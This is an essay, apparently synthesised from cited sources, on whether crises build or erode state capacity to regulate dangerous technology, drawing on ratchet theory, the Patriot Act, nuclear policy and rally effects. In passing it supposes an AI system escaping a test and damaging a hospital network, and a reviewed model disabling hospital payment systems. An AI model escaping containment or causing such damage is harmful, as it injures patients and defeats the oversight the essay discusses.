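# Whether crises expand or erode state capacity to govern dangerous technology

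## What state capacity is and how a crisis can change it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Political scientists have long asked whether wars, disasters and other crises build or erode that ability, and the question now comes up in debates about the risks of advanced AI. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is less dangerous where someone outside the company that built it can find the fault and order a remedy. Much of that work would fall to governments. People who write about AI risk disagree over whether a serious AI shock, short of catastrophe, would leave governments better or worse at finding such faults and ordering remedies.

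One view is that shocks weaken the institutions that correct mistakes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls its version the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI disruptions that matter only locally add up, interact, and gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop in which institutions' dependence on AI weakens a society's protection against catastrophe, and catastrophe speeds up the loss of human control. The paper adds that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions for revising an arrangement, so an argument of this kind for existential risk must explain how those options disappear for good. Lasting damage to state capacity is one possible explanation.

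A formula in the same paper shows where capacity enters. The probability that a catastrophe happens and also ends in an existential outcome, such as human extinction, is

$$p_{\text{cat}}\,(1 - Q_{\text{cat}})$$

where $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability of the catastrophe and $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that people avoid the existential outcome once the catastrophe has happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first is 10 percent and the second 90 percent. The risk is then 1 percent. An earlier, smaller shock that left institutions weaker and cut $Q_{\text{cat}}$ to 80 percent would double it. If the earlier shock instead produced a competent regulator who halved $p_{\text{cat}}$, the risk would fall to 0.5 percent.

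The other side replies that disasters are how countries come to have regulators at all. The United States created the Department of Homeland Security in direct response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to an article on the site of IATP, a policy institute. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) summarises an older theory behind this reply, the historian Charles Tilly's account of Europe, in which the need to defend and conquer territory drove rulers to develop the means to tax, raise armies and provide public goods. Some people in AI safety expect a "warning shot", an AI incident short of catastrophe that shows people a larger danger to come, to do something similar for AI. But a new department is by itself weak evidence of greater state capacity, because a legislature can create one quickly and fill it with people already doing the work elsewhere.

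The dispute matters even to readers who doubt that AI could end humanity. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that developers cannot foresee every route to harm while they train a model, so they and the affected institutions must work together to respond quickly when harm appears. It gives the modest example of AI agents overwhelming the systems through which the public sends submissions to government. A government office will respond slowly to such a problem if it lost its specialists in an earlier emergency.

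### Ability, size and scope

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann uses the Red Queen to illustrate despotic power with little infrastructural power, since she can have anyone beheaded but has trouble reaching people once they are out of her sight. A modern tax office cannot act so arbitrarily, but it collects money at source from most of the population. Mann describes the capitalist democracies as despotically weak and infrastructurally strong.

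State capacity usually means infrastructural power, which is easy to confuse with despotic power in an emergency. A decree adds to despotic power overnight but may do nothing to extend the state's reach. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural reach for their despotic powers, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. The two kinds of power are not wholly separate, though. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), a study of the United States, raises the possibility that infrastructural power comes to serve despotic ends in wartime.

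Mann added that democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weak groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones. A government that can tax every household may therefore still struggle to make a few rich AI developers open their models to inspectors.

Capacity also differs from scope, which is the number of functions a state takes on. Fukuyama's *State-Building* (2004) ranked those functions from minimal ones, such as defence and property rights, to activist ones, such as industrial policy. Strength is how well the state performs the functions it has taken on. On Fukuyama's account, the United States takes on comparatively little and enforces it very well, while other states can be "simultaneously large and weak", in the words of an essay on History News Network. A law that brings AI models under government supervision widens the state's scope on the day it takes effect, whether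 or not the state is able to supervise them. Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) defined governance as the ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, and left the merit of the rules out of the definition.

Size, in the sense of staff and spending, is a poor guide to capacity too. The best evidence comes from Hanson and Sigman, who estimated the capacity of up to 163 countries a year between 1960 and 2015. They defined it as the ability to perform a modern state's core functions: external defence, internal order, the infrastructure an economy needs, and the raising of revenue. They then gathered 21 indicators of how well states tax, coerce and administer. Since nobody can observe capacity directly, they treated it as a hidden quantity that each indicator reflects imperfectly:

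$$x_{kit} = c_k + \lambda_k y_{it} + \varepsilon_{ki}$$

Here $x_{kit}$ is the value of indicator $k$ for country $i$ in year $t$, $y_{it}$ is the country's hidden level of capacity, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the indicator moves with capacity, $c_k$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{ki}$ is error. A statistical procedure uses all the indicators to estimate the levels of capacity most likely to have produced them.

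The resulting score correlates at 0.83 with the World Bank's rating of a country's statistical system and at 0.81 with ratings of its bureaucracy, but at only 0.03 with the number of police officers per head. One explanation Hanson and Sigman offer is that rulers of weak states, or of states in conflict, hire more security staff because they are weak. A regulator that adds staff after a disaster could also be doing so because it is weak. The score does seem to measure real ability. Other researchers had mailed ten letters to undeliverable addresses in each of 159 countries. After adjusting for income per head, a capacity score one point higher, on a scale of about five points, was associated with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher.

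### The four components

A national score is too coarse to measure the capacity of a single agency that oversees a dangerous technology. That capacity depends on the agency's legal authority, expertise, resources and legitimacy.

Legal authority is the power that statute gives an agency to demand documents, inspect premises, impose fines or stop a product. Passing more laws does not always increase that authority. Fukuyama argues that government works best when officials have a moderate amount of autonomy, and that capable agencies need more autonomy than weak ones. If a legislature responds to a disaster by granting new powers with detailed instructions on how to use them, it may leave a capable agency less able to act.

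Expertise is the staff's knowledge of the technology. Fukuyama divides capacity into professionalism and resources, and he doubts any government can raise professionalism quickly. *The Imperative of State-Building* (2004) similarly argues that donors to weak states know how to transfer money, people and technology, but that a working institution also needs habits of mind. Resources are the budget, staff positions and equipment, which for an AI regulator would include computing power.

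An agency has legitimacy when the public and the firms it regulates accept its right to give orders. Hanson and Sigman deliberately leave judgements about legitimate power out of their measure, which makes sense for comparing dictatorships with democracies. A measure of a regulator's capacity should include legitimacy, because firms hand over most of what an agency asks for if they accept its authority, and otherwise it has to go to court for every file.

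A hypothetical agency shows how a crisis can push these components in opposite directions. The Model Inspectorate has 40 engineers and a small budget. It can ask AI developers for test results but cannot compel them, though they mostly comply. Then a model that the Inspectorate had reviewed without objection disables hospital payment systems for a week. Within a year, the legislature doubles the Inspectorate's budget and gives it the power to enter laboratories and impose fines. But 15 engineers leave that same year, some worn out by an inquiry into the failure and others to do compliance work for developers at three times the pay. The inquiry finds that the Inspectorate missed an obvious warning, newspapers call for its abolition, and two developers challenge its first orders in court.

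The Inspectorate has gained legal authority and resources but lost expertise and legitimacy. Adding up these changes would not show whether it is better off, because the components of capacity depend on one another. A power of entry is of little use if nobody who enters can read the test logs. Hanson and Sigman found a comparable dependence in whole states. They could not statistically separate the abilities to tax, coerce and administer, and they concluded that strength in any one probably requires some strength in the others. The components also change at different speeds. A single vote provides the new budget, while replacements may need years to learn what the 15 engineers who left knew.

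### Capacity relative to the task

An agency can improve and still fall behind. Relative capacity expresses this as a ratio:

$$\text{relative capacity} = \frac{\text{ability}}{\text{difficulty of the task}}$$

If the Inspectorate's ability rises by half while the models it examines become three times as hard to examine, its relative capacity halves, even though its budget and powers have grown. Neither quantity has a natural unit, so in practice an observer can learn little more from the ratio than whether relative capacity is rising or falling.

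Two research projects have nevertheless come close to measuring it. In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues (2023) object that earlier work judged capacity "in absolute rather than relative terms". They listed every problem that environmental policy might address and every type of instrument a government might apply to it, then calculated what share of the possible combinations each of 21 rich democracies had in force between 1976 and 2018. Portugal's share rose from 2 percent to 33 percent. They used this share as the measure of burden and divided it by an estimate of administrative capacity, which gives the inverse of the ratio above. They found that policies generally worked less well where the burden outgrew the capacity.

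Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) report in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on overloaded agencies, that the average stock of environmental policies across six countries grew by 662 percent between 1976 and 2020. Over the same period, administrative resources stagnated or, in many cases, shrank. Britain's Environment Agency received new responsibilities along with large budget cuts. Officials in such agencies cope by triage, delaying or abandoning some of their duties.

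Both works trace the gap largely to incentives. Politicians earn credit for a new policy, but few voters notice who paid for the inspectors. That incentive is presumably strongest just after a disaster, when the public wants to see a response. Procedural rules can counter it. Knill and colleagues report that procedures at Denmark's environmental agency require policymakers to assess whether a new regulation is feasible before they enact it. But a count of policies measures only the part of the burden that legislators create. An AI regulator's work can get harder in a year when the legislature passes nothing, because developers have released more capable models.

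Resistance from those being regulated also affects how well a state can govern. Fukuyama cites the political scientist Joel Migdal, for whom a government's ability to regulate a society depends on the ratio between the state's capacity and the society's own organisation. Two equally able regulators will get different results if one faces a better organised industry. A crisis can weaken or strengthen an industry's resistance, since it may shame companies into silence or push them to build a lobby.

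### Kinds of crisis

Crises differ in who caused the harm, how long it lasts and what the responsible agency has to do in the meantime. An industrial accident is usually short and caused by a company in the regulated industry, often after a regulator had approved the plant or product. After an enemy attack, the public is readier to support its government, but funding may go to security services that do not oversee the technology. War can last for years and forces the state to tax and organise on a scale it would not attempt in peacetime, but it can also destroy the state.

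In an epidemic, the agency has to work at its limit for months while the public judges its advice every day, which strains its staff and the public's trust in it. A financial crash hits many firms at once and cuts tax revenue when the demand for supervision is highest.

AI incidents do not fit neatly into any of these. If an AI system escaped from a test and damaged a hospital's network, its developers would probably call it an accident and the hospital might well call it an attack. The choice of word would influence which agency got the money and whether anyone examined the regulator's conduct.

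### What a fair test needs

To show that a crisis built or damaged capacity, one needs to know what capacity was before the crisis, what it was several years later, and what it would probably have been without the crisis. Most popular claims include the first two at best. Suppose a regulator had 100 inspectors when disaster struck, had been adding five a year, and has 140 five years later. It gained 40 inspectors but would have gained 25 on the old trend, so the crisis accounts for 15. A similar agency in a country that escaped the disaster would provide a second estimate of what would have happened without it, as would a bill already before the legislature when the disaster happened.

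To tell whether a crisis has lastingly expanded state capacity, researchers have to measure it again after the emergency money has run out. Many scholars describe a ratchet effect, in which government grows during a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back, so a measurement taken at the peak would include both lasting and temporary gains.

Government inaction may reflect a lack of capacity or a political choice. The United States raised far more tax during both World Wars than it does in peacetime, and Fukuyama attributes the lower peacetime level to political choice. Similarly, a regulator that issues no fines after a crisis may be unable to issue them or may have orders not to. Fukuyama also rejects results as a measure of capacity because they depend on much besides the government. This is especially true of rare disasters, since ten years without one may be due to luck.

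The broadest evidence on crises and capacity falls well short of this standard. Marginal Revolution's *An index for state capacity* (2022), a post on an economics blog, describes a second national index, in which a history of warfare predicts higher capacity. That is a correlation, and it leaves out the states that war destroyed, which would have lowered the average. In Hanson and Sigman's figures, countries that had been through wars were among both those that lost the most capacity between 1975 and 2015 (Somalia, Syria, Libya and Iraq) and those that gained the most (Uganda, Rwanda and Nicaragua).

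National indices provide little further evidence on this question. The *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, as distributed by QoG, a research institute in Gothenburg, still ends in 2015, too early for the pandemic or any recent AI incident. A single score also hides differences within a government. Fukuyama notes that Brazil has "islands of excellence" that a national average would miss, and researchers there have measured more than 300 federal agencies individually. Evidence about an individual regulator has to come from its staff records, budgets, governing statutes and court rulings on challenges to its orders.

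## How emergency powers and spending outlast the emergency

The American economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that a series of national crises wore away the barriers that had kept the US federal government small, and that each crisis left legacies that lasted long after it was over. Many economists reject the theory. They disagree with Higgs partly over what should count as government growth, and how much we can learn from the theory about state capacity also depends on that definition.

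### Higgs's five stages

Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* (2024), describes the model in five stages. In normality before the crisis, government grows at its ordinary rate. Expansion begins when a crisis breaks out and citizens call on the government to "do something". The government spends more and takes on new functions until its growth peaks, which is the maturity stage. In retrenchment, it gives up some of what it gained. In normality after the crisis, ordinary growth resumes, but on a higher path than government would have followed without the crisis, and the gap between the two paths is the ratchet effect.

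Emergency powers outlast the emergency partly for legal reasons. Higgs explains in *Government Growth* that wartime powers tend to remain in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Opponents need a majority to remove such a measure, and a ruling that upheld one emergency power is a precedent for the next.

New agencies and programmes also create groups of people who benefit from them. The Social Security pension system and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, both date from the New Deal, President Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. Pensioners will defend the programme that pays them, while each taxpayer loses too little to organise against it.

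Higgs puts beliefs at the centre of the theory. Many Americans who had opposed big government as late as 1930 changed their minds over fifteen years of depression and war, and in the Employment Act of 1946 the federal government pledged to go on managing the economy in peacetime. Coyne reports three ways in which a crisis can change beliefs like this:

- The government repeals some emergency measures, which reassures people who feared losing their freedoms for good.
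- Some people do well out of the new arrangements and come to approve of them.
- Officials get better at running controls, so the public finds the controls less irksome.

Younger people have never known life without the emergency powers and spending. Income-tax withholding, in which employers deduct the tax before they pay wages, is probably an example of officials getting better at collecting taxes. Coyne lists it among the collection methods that tend to stay after a war.

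The beliefs citizens hold before a crisis also matter, since they will only demand government action if they already think it is the government's job to act. Higgs thinks American elites came to that view in the Progressive Era, the period of reform just before the First World War. So the theory doesn't predict that every crisis in every country will lead to a larger government afterward.

### Peacock and Wiseman's displacement effect

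The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had proposed a similar theory in 1961. They noticed that British government spending looked like a series of plateaus separated by peaks, which came with wars and preparations for war. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010) summarises Peacock and Wiseman's explanation. In peacetime, governments would like to spend more than voters will let them raise in tax. War makes people accept taxes they would previously have refused, and they remain more tolerant of taxation after the war ends. The government can then pay for programmes it already wanted. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

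Peacock and Wiseman attribute the lasting effects of crises to higher tax revenue, while Higgs also attributes them to changes in law and belief. The two theories therefore disagree about crises that cost the government little. According to Peacock and Wiseman, a crisis that requires no new taxes should leave spending where it was. Higgs argues that even a cheap crisis can have large lasting effects. He points out that the Social Security Act of 1935 widened the federal government's power and scope two decades before it had a major effect on spending. An AI incident would probably cost the government little, because a law requiring developers to test their models costs far less than a war.

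Later economists extended the idea to recessions. Richard Bird argued that governments are slow to cut planned spending when output falls, so it rises as a share of the economy. James Buchanan and Richard Wagner blamed politicians who run deficits in bad years and fail to run matching surpluses in good ones.

### Measuring what remains

All these theories concern the part of a crisis increase that survives. One way to measure it is

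$$R = \frac{G_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{peak}} - N_{\text{peak}}}$$

where $G$ is actual government spending as a share of GDP and $N$ is the share it would have reached with no crisis. $R$ is 0 if spending returns all the way to the no-crisis trend and 1 if the whole increase stays.

Suppose government spending is 20 percent of GDP when a war begins and had been rising by half a point a year. It peaks in year 4 at 40 percent, against a trend value of 22, so the crisis increase is 18 points. By year 10 spending has fallen to 28 percent, against a trend value of 25. Three of the 18 points remain, so $R$ is about 17 percent. If the trend were ignored, 8 of 20 points would appear to remain, or 40 percent.

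The answer depends heavily on the pre-war trend. If the share had been rising by 0.8 points a year, it would have reached 28 percent by year 10 without the war, and $R$ would be zero. Nobody can observe what spending would have been without the crisis, so economists can disagree about whether the same figures show a ratchet. A crisis might also make government grow faster afterwards. The gap would then widen over time, and a measurement at ten years would understate the long-run effect.

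### What statistical tests have found

Durevall and Henrekson assembled annual figures for government spending as a share of GDP in Sweden from 1800 to 2006 and in Britain from 1830 to 2006. They looked for displacement, meaning a sharp rise with no comparable fall afterwards, by plotting each year's share against its earlier peak. They found it in both countries around the First World War. After the Second World War, they could see it in Britain only by ignoring the underlying trend, and in Sweden rapid spending growth in the 1950s and 1960s hid any sign of it. Swedish spending peaked again in the economic crises of 1982 and 1993 and fell after both.

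They tested the recession version of the theory with a regression, which in simplified form is

$$g_t = a + c\,g_{t-1} + b_P P_t + b_N N_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the logarithm of the spending share in year $t$. $P_t$ is how far output per head is above its trend in a good year, and $N_t$ is how far it is below trend in a bad year, written as a negative number. If spending holds steady while output swings, both $b_P$ and $b_N$ are negative. A ratchet requires $b_N$ to be more negative than $b_P$. If $b_N = -0.8$ and $b_P = -0.3$, for instance, output 5 percent below trend would raise the spending share by about 4 percent, while output 5 percent above trend would lower it by 1.5 percent, so each cycle would leave government a little larger.

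The full version, with further time lags, gave little support to the theory. Durevall and Henrekson found no statistically significant ratchet in Sweden in any period once they allowed for the following year's adjustments. They did find one in Britain between the wars, though from very few observations. British spending after 1948 was also asymmetric, and they calculate that this added almost 10 percentage points to the spending share by 1984, about 70 percent of the share's total growth. But the asymmetry came from large increases in good years, the reverse of a crisis ratchet, and was significant only at the 10 percent level.

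Income and age structure explain more of the growth in government spending than crises do. Durevall and Henrekson found that spending and income per head moved together in Sweden and Britain from 1920 to 2006, after allowing for the proportion of children and old people in the population. A 1 percent rise in income per head went with a rise of about 0.7 percent in the spending share in Sweden and 0.6 percent in Britain. If spending follows income and age structure over the long run, crises can't be its only cause. Durevall and Henrekson conclude that the ratchet effect is not a general cause of government growth.

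This is good evidence against the ratchet as a law of public finance, but weaker evidence about wars and disasters, because the regressions cover ordinary booms and slumps, and the check on wars is a visual inspection of graphs for two countries. Other tests have produced conflicting results. Durevall and Henrekson cite a 1977 study by Diamond that found no displacement effect, and a 1998 study by Goff that found lasting effects from shocks to US spending between 1889 and 1995, especially after 1930. Durevall and Henrekson object that lasting shocks don't by themselves make government grow, because downward shocks may last as well.

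The chapter *Crises and government* (2018) measured changes in government over the five and ten years after financial crises. It found that currency crises were associated with a larger government after five years and an even larger increase after ten. A temporary burst of emergency spending should have faded by then. The pattern doesn't quite fit Higgs's model either, since retrenchment should shrink the increase over time. Countries with weak institutions may also be prone to both currency crises and rising spending, and the chapter acknowledges that government size and institutional quality can influence each other.

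Evidence from the pandemic is too recent to settle much. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* found that regulatory restrictions related to COVID-19 in the American states grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021. Both intervals fall within the emergency, so in Higgs's terms they show only expansion.

### The Swedish objection

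The economist Tyler Cowen raised the best-known objection to Higgs. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the developed world's largest governments relative to its economy. Cowen added that many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and that several grew a great deal in the 1970s after a prosperous and relatively calm decade.

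The figures that Higgs reproduces in *Government Growth* show both the strength of the theory and the force of the objection.

| Government spending, % of GDP | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 |
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 31.4 |

Britain's public spending as a share of GDP doubled across the First World War and was higher still in 1937, while neutral Sweden's barely moved between 1913 and 1920. Durevall and Henrekson, using a different series, do find some lasting rise in Swedish spending at that time. Sweden had nearly caught up with Britain by 1960, and its share rose another 29 percentage points over the next twenty years, in peacetime. War may explain why Britain got a large government first, but Sweden evidently got one without fighting a war.

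In a 2014 post for Econlib, an economics site, Bryan Caplan replied that Sweden had not really escaped the crisis. Its government's share of national product rose by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, against 35 in the United States, because staying neutral was expensive too. Cowen answered in the comments that Swedish spending later returned to its long-run trend, so the wartime rise couldn't explain the large state that followed. Caplan replied that the trend had steepened in the 1930s and that only part of the wartime increase had gone away. Caplan shows that Sweden is a poor example of a country without a crisis. But the trend without the crisis is again unobserved, so his figures don't establish that the crisis caused government to grow in the 1950s and after.

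Higgs never claimed that crises were necessary for government to grow. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he complains that economists keep treating his ratchet theory as one about spending, when the more important legacies are institutional and ideological. His example is the generation of Americans who worked in the War Department and the intelligence services during the Second World War. They went back to their law offices and universities with new contacts and a lasting taste for government service, and they shaped US foreign policy for decades in ways that spending figures would not show.

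Higgs is right that measuring spending misses a lot, but his reply makes the theory harder to refute, since an economist who finds no ratchet in the budget can be told to look for one in people's attitudes. A narrower claim survives Cowen's objection, that crises can lead to particular laws and agencies which then last. That still matters for the oversight of a technology, where a single statute may make most of the difference.

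### Who keeps the gains in place

If only some emergency measures last, a theory of the ratchet should explain which ones. *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak, 2025) restates Higgs's theory with more attention to the people who defend these measures. "Endogenous" means that crises and the responses to them arise partly within the political system. In this account, groups that gained privileges and income from a crisis use moral arguments as well as self-interest to keep them. Novak also disputes the common view that recent decades have been marked by austerity and shrinking government.

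*Endogenous Ratcheting* appeared in a set of papers on Higgs that Hall and Yonk (2025) introduce in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*. Another paper in the set offers a possible example. Denkyirah and March studied Operation Warp Speed, the partnership between US agencies and six private developers to produce COVID-19 vaccines, and found that the federal government kept funding production after the emergency had ended and public demand had fallen sharply. The vaccine makers had an obvious interest in the arrangement, and officials could defend it on public health grounds.

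One could test Novak's account by comparing emergency measures that have organised beneficiaries with measures that have none. Suppose a government responded to an AI disaster with subsidies for secure computing centres and a new budget for inspecting developers. The developers would lobby to keep the subsidies but would have little reason to defend the inspection budget. Government spending on AI could therefore stay high after the emergency while oversight fell back almost to its earlier level.

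Rivalry between states can also keep emergency measures in place. Yonk and Stamm, in the same set of papers, argue that the United States and China each treat the other's expansions of power as a crisis, so neither gets much chance to scale back its own powers.

### Nuclear weapons

In *The Nuclear Ratchet*, Coyne and Hall (2025) apply Higgs's model to nuclear weapons, a dangerous technology that the state built. Fear of Nazi Germany led the United States to develop them, and rivalry with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union then led it to build them in large numbers. Hall and Yonk explain that the article extends the model to such "compounded" crises. When a second emergency soon follows the first, the government may start expanding again before it has finished retrenching.

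The US stockpile has nevertheless shrunk considerably. By the government's count, it peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. *The Next Chapter in US Nuclear Policy* (2024) gives a recent figure of 3,750 active and inactive warheads, with about 2,000 more awaiting dismantlement. If we assume that the United States would have built none without the two crises, $R$ is about 12 percent, or 19 percent with the retired warheads included. Coyne and Hall attribute both this reduction and the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 largely to ideology, which can restrain a government as well as enlarge it. The reduction could instead be due to arms-control treaties and more accurate missiles, which reduced the need for a huge arsenal.

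However, a count of warheads understates how much of the nuclear weapons program remains. The laboratories, the secrecy rules and the authority to design new weapons have outlasted most of the arsenal. In October 2023, the Biden administration announced a new bomb, the B61-13, with a yield well above that of the Hiroshima bomb. The nuclear ratchet is much stronger for institutions than for the number of weapons, largely as Higgs would expect.

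### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act is a complicated example of a ratchet because Congress tried to make some of these powers temporary. Section 224 set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005, but most of the rest of the Act had no expiry date. Libertarian writers often cite the Act as a ratchet, and Mises Wire's *The “Ratchet Effect”* lists it among examples from the Depression to the pandemic.

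An expiry date means that supporters of a power need a majority to keep it, rather than opponents needing one to repeal it. Supporters of the Patriot Act's 16 expiring provisions first won such a majority in March 2006, when Congress, after two short extensions, made 14 of them permanent. It kept expiry dates on roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, and on section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records with an order from a secret court.

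Congress renewed those two provisions repeatedly over the next nine years. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Both provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015, when the Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The next day President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them until December 2019 but banned the bulk collection. After one more short extension, they lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The two chambers could not agree on a renewal that year, but the FBI could still use the provisions in investigations that had already begun.

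Fourteen of the Patriot Act's 16 temporary powers became permanent, which by a simple count is a strong ratchet effect. But section 215 was among the Act's most contentious powers, and its expiry date gave opponents a chance to narrow it and, after almost twenty years and a major leak, to let it lapse. The first expiry date probably came too early for a real review, because in 2006 the September 11 attacks were still recent and most members of Congress had little public evidence of how the agencies were using the powers.

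### More government without more skill

When a ratchet occurs, it increases two of the four components of capacity, legal authority and resources. The theory does not require expertise or legitimacy to grow with them. Higgs comes closest to explaining how skill grows when he observes that officials get better at running controls during a crisis, and tax withholding did make the state more capable. But those officials had years of war in which to practise. The wartime nuclear programme also gave the government its own experts, because the government hired the physicists and built the bombs. A regulator of private AI developers would have to recruit from the firms it oversees, and its staff would learn little from an emergency that lasted a few weeks.

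An agency can also receive more money after a failure. Coyne, summarising Higgs's later work, notes that the US Department of Defense received increasing funds in response to the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks, even though it couldn't pass a federally required financial audit. This shows that Congress will enlarge a budget without first establishing where the money goes, though a failed audit doesn't prove that a department is bad at defence.

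The duties that a crisis leaves behind may also outgrow the staff. Hall and Yonk report that the US federal workforce grew by a little over half, from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024. The Federal Register, which publishes federal rules, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023. Page counts are a crude measure of regulation because the Register also prints proposals and notices, and the federal workforce figures exclude state and local governments, which hired far more people over the period. Still, the Register grew much faster than the federal workforce, which is consistent with Knill and colleagues' description of overloaded environmental agencies.

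A ratchet can even reduce a regulator's capacity relative to its duties. For example, a regulator might have 10 specialists who review 10 AI models a year. After a disaster, the legislature orders it to review 30 models a year and gives it enough emergency money to employ 60 specialists, or two per review. Five years later, the emergency money has run out and only 20 specialists remain, but the law still requires 30 reviews. The regulator now has twice the staff it had before the disaster but three times the reviews, so each review gets a third less staff time.

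## How public support rises after a shock and how long it lasts

Higgs's ratchet starts when citizens in a crisis call on their government to act. Support for the government often jumps at the same time. Political scientists call this short-lived jump a rally effect, and it may help a leader pass laws and budgets that had no chance a month earlier. But a rally that fades before the legislature votes does little for state capacity, so its duration matters at least as much as its size.

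### Mueller's rally events

The political scientist John Mueller named the rally-around-the-flag effect in 1970, in a study of why American presidents' approval ratings rise and fall. His definition, summarised in *Who rallies around the flag?* (Hegewald and Schraff, 2022), requires an event to be international, to involve the national leader directly, and to be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 qualifies. Mueller left out strikes, riots and scandals, which he expected to divide the public. An event could raise approval even if it went badly for the president. John F. Kennedy's approval rose by about five points after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.

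Between 1945 and January 1969, pollsters asked Americans some 300 times whether they approved of the president's performance. Mueller ran a regression on the answers, which in simplified form is

$$P_t = a - b_T T_t - b_R R_t - b_E E_t - b_W W_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the approval rating, $T_t$ is the president's time in office, $R_t$ is the number of years since the last rally event, $E_t$ is any rise in unemployment since the term began, and $W_t$ marks wartime. Mueller estimated $b_R$ at five or six percentage points per year. Other things being equal, a president two years past the last rally event would therefore be 10 to 12 points less popular than one whose last rally event had just occurred.

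That estimate is a poor guide to how long any particular rally lasts. Because $R_t$ measures only elapsed time, the regression assumes that every event lifts approval by the same amount and that the gain fades at the same steady rate. Mueller also counted the start of each presidential term as a rally event, and new presidents tend to be popular anyway. When the political scientist Samuel Kernell removed those starting points, the link between rallies and popularity turned negative for Truman, Eisenhower and Johnson, and was only weakly positive for Kennedy and Nixon, according to adambrown.info's *Kernell*, a set of notes on his critique. In Kernell's own version, the value of each rally shrinks to zero over five months.

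### Why people rally

*Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) divides explanations for the rise in support into two schools. In the first, which follows Mueller, the cause is patriotism. When a country is threatened from outside, its people unite around national symbols, including the president.

The political scientist Richard Brody thought the public mostly took its cues from politicians and the press. At the start of a crisis, the executive has nearly all the information. Opposition leaders know too little to criticise the president safely, so they keep quiet or offer their support, and journalists have no prominent critics to quote. Voters hear almost no criticism, and the president's approval rises.

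These accounts differ on when a rally should end. If patriotism drives it, it should last about as long as people feel threatened. On Brody's account, it ends when opposition leaders start criticising again, even if the danger remains, and it may never begin if they criticise from the first day. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in practice, because opposition politicians feel patriotic too, and they may hold back criticism because the polls show a popular president. Brody's mechanism matters more directly for legislation, since the politicians who have stopped criticising the executive are often the ones whose votes it needs.

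Hegewald and Schraff also describe a later explanation, that angry people support a leader because they want retaliation. This explanation would apply only where there is someone to retaliate against.

### The rally after 11 September 2001

Gallup found 51 percent of Americans approving of President George W. Bush just before the September 11 attacks, 86 percent a few days afterwards and 90 percent later that month. It was the largest jump Gallup had recorded. Al Gore, who had narrowly lost the presidency to Bush ten months earlier, publicly called him "my commander in chief", which is how Brody would expect the opposition to behave.

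President Roosevelt's approval rose by only 12 points after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, compared with 39 points for Bush. Roosevelt was already at about 72 percent, so he had fewer people left to win over, but this explains only part of the difference. He gained 43 percent of the 28 points available to him, while Bush gained 80 percent of the 49 available to him.

Bush's rating was in the high 60s a year after the attacks and in the high 50s just before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, which set off a second and smaller rally. One way to compare rallies is by their half-life, the time it takes for half of the gain over the pre-crisis level to disappear:

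$$h = \frac{t}{\log_2 (S_0 / S_t)}$$

Bush's gain in approval was 39 points at its peak ($S_0$) and 15 to 19 points a year later ($S_t$, where $t$ is 12 months), which gives a half-life of roughly nine to twelve months. This assumes that his rating would otherwise have stayed at 51 percent, which nobody can check.

Trust in the government faded faster. In Brookings Institution surveys, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time rose from 29 percent in July 2001 to 57 percent in October, then fell to 40 percent by May 2002. The half-life of that gain was about five months. A regulator's legitimacy depends more on this kind of trust than on a president's popularity, so a rally would probably help an agency for less time than approval ratings suggest.

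The Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1 within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, while trust in government and President Bush's approval rating were both still high. The law creating the Department of Homeland Security took 14 months. By then most of the gain in trust had probably gone, but Bush's approval rating was still in the 60s.

### The rallies of early 2020

Many countries had a rally in public support during the COVID-19 pandemic, although Mueller's theory gave little reason to expect one without a human enemy. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* cites studies that found more trust in government during the first 18 days of New Zealand's lockdown, and more trust in political institutions among unemployed Danes during the first three weeks of Denmark's.

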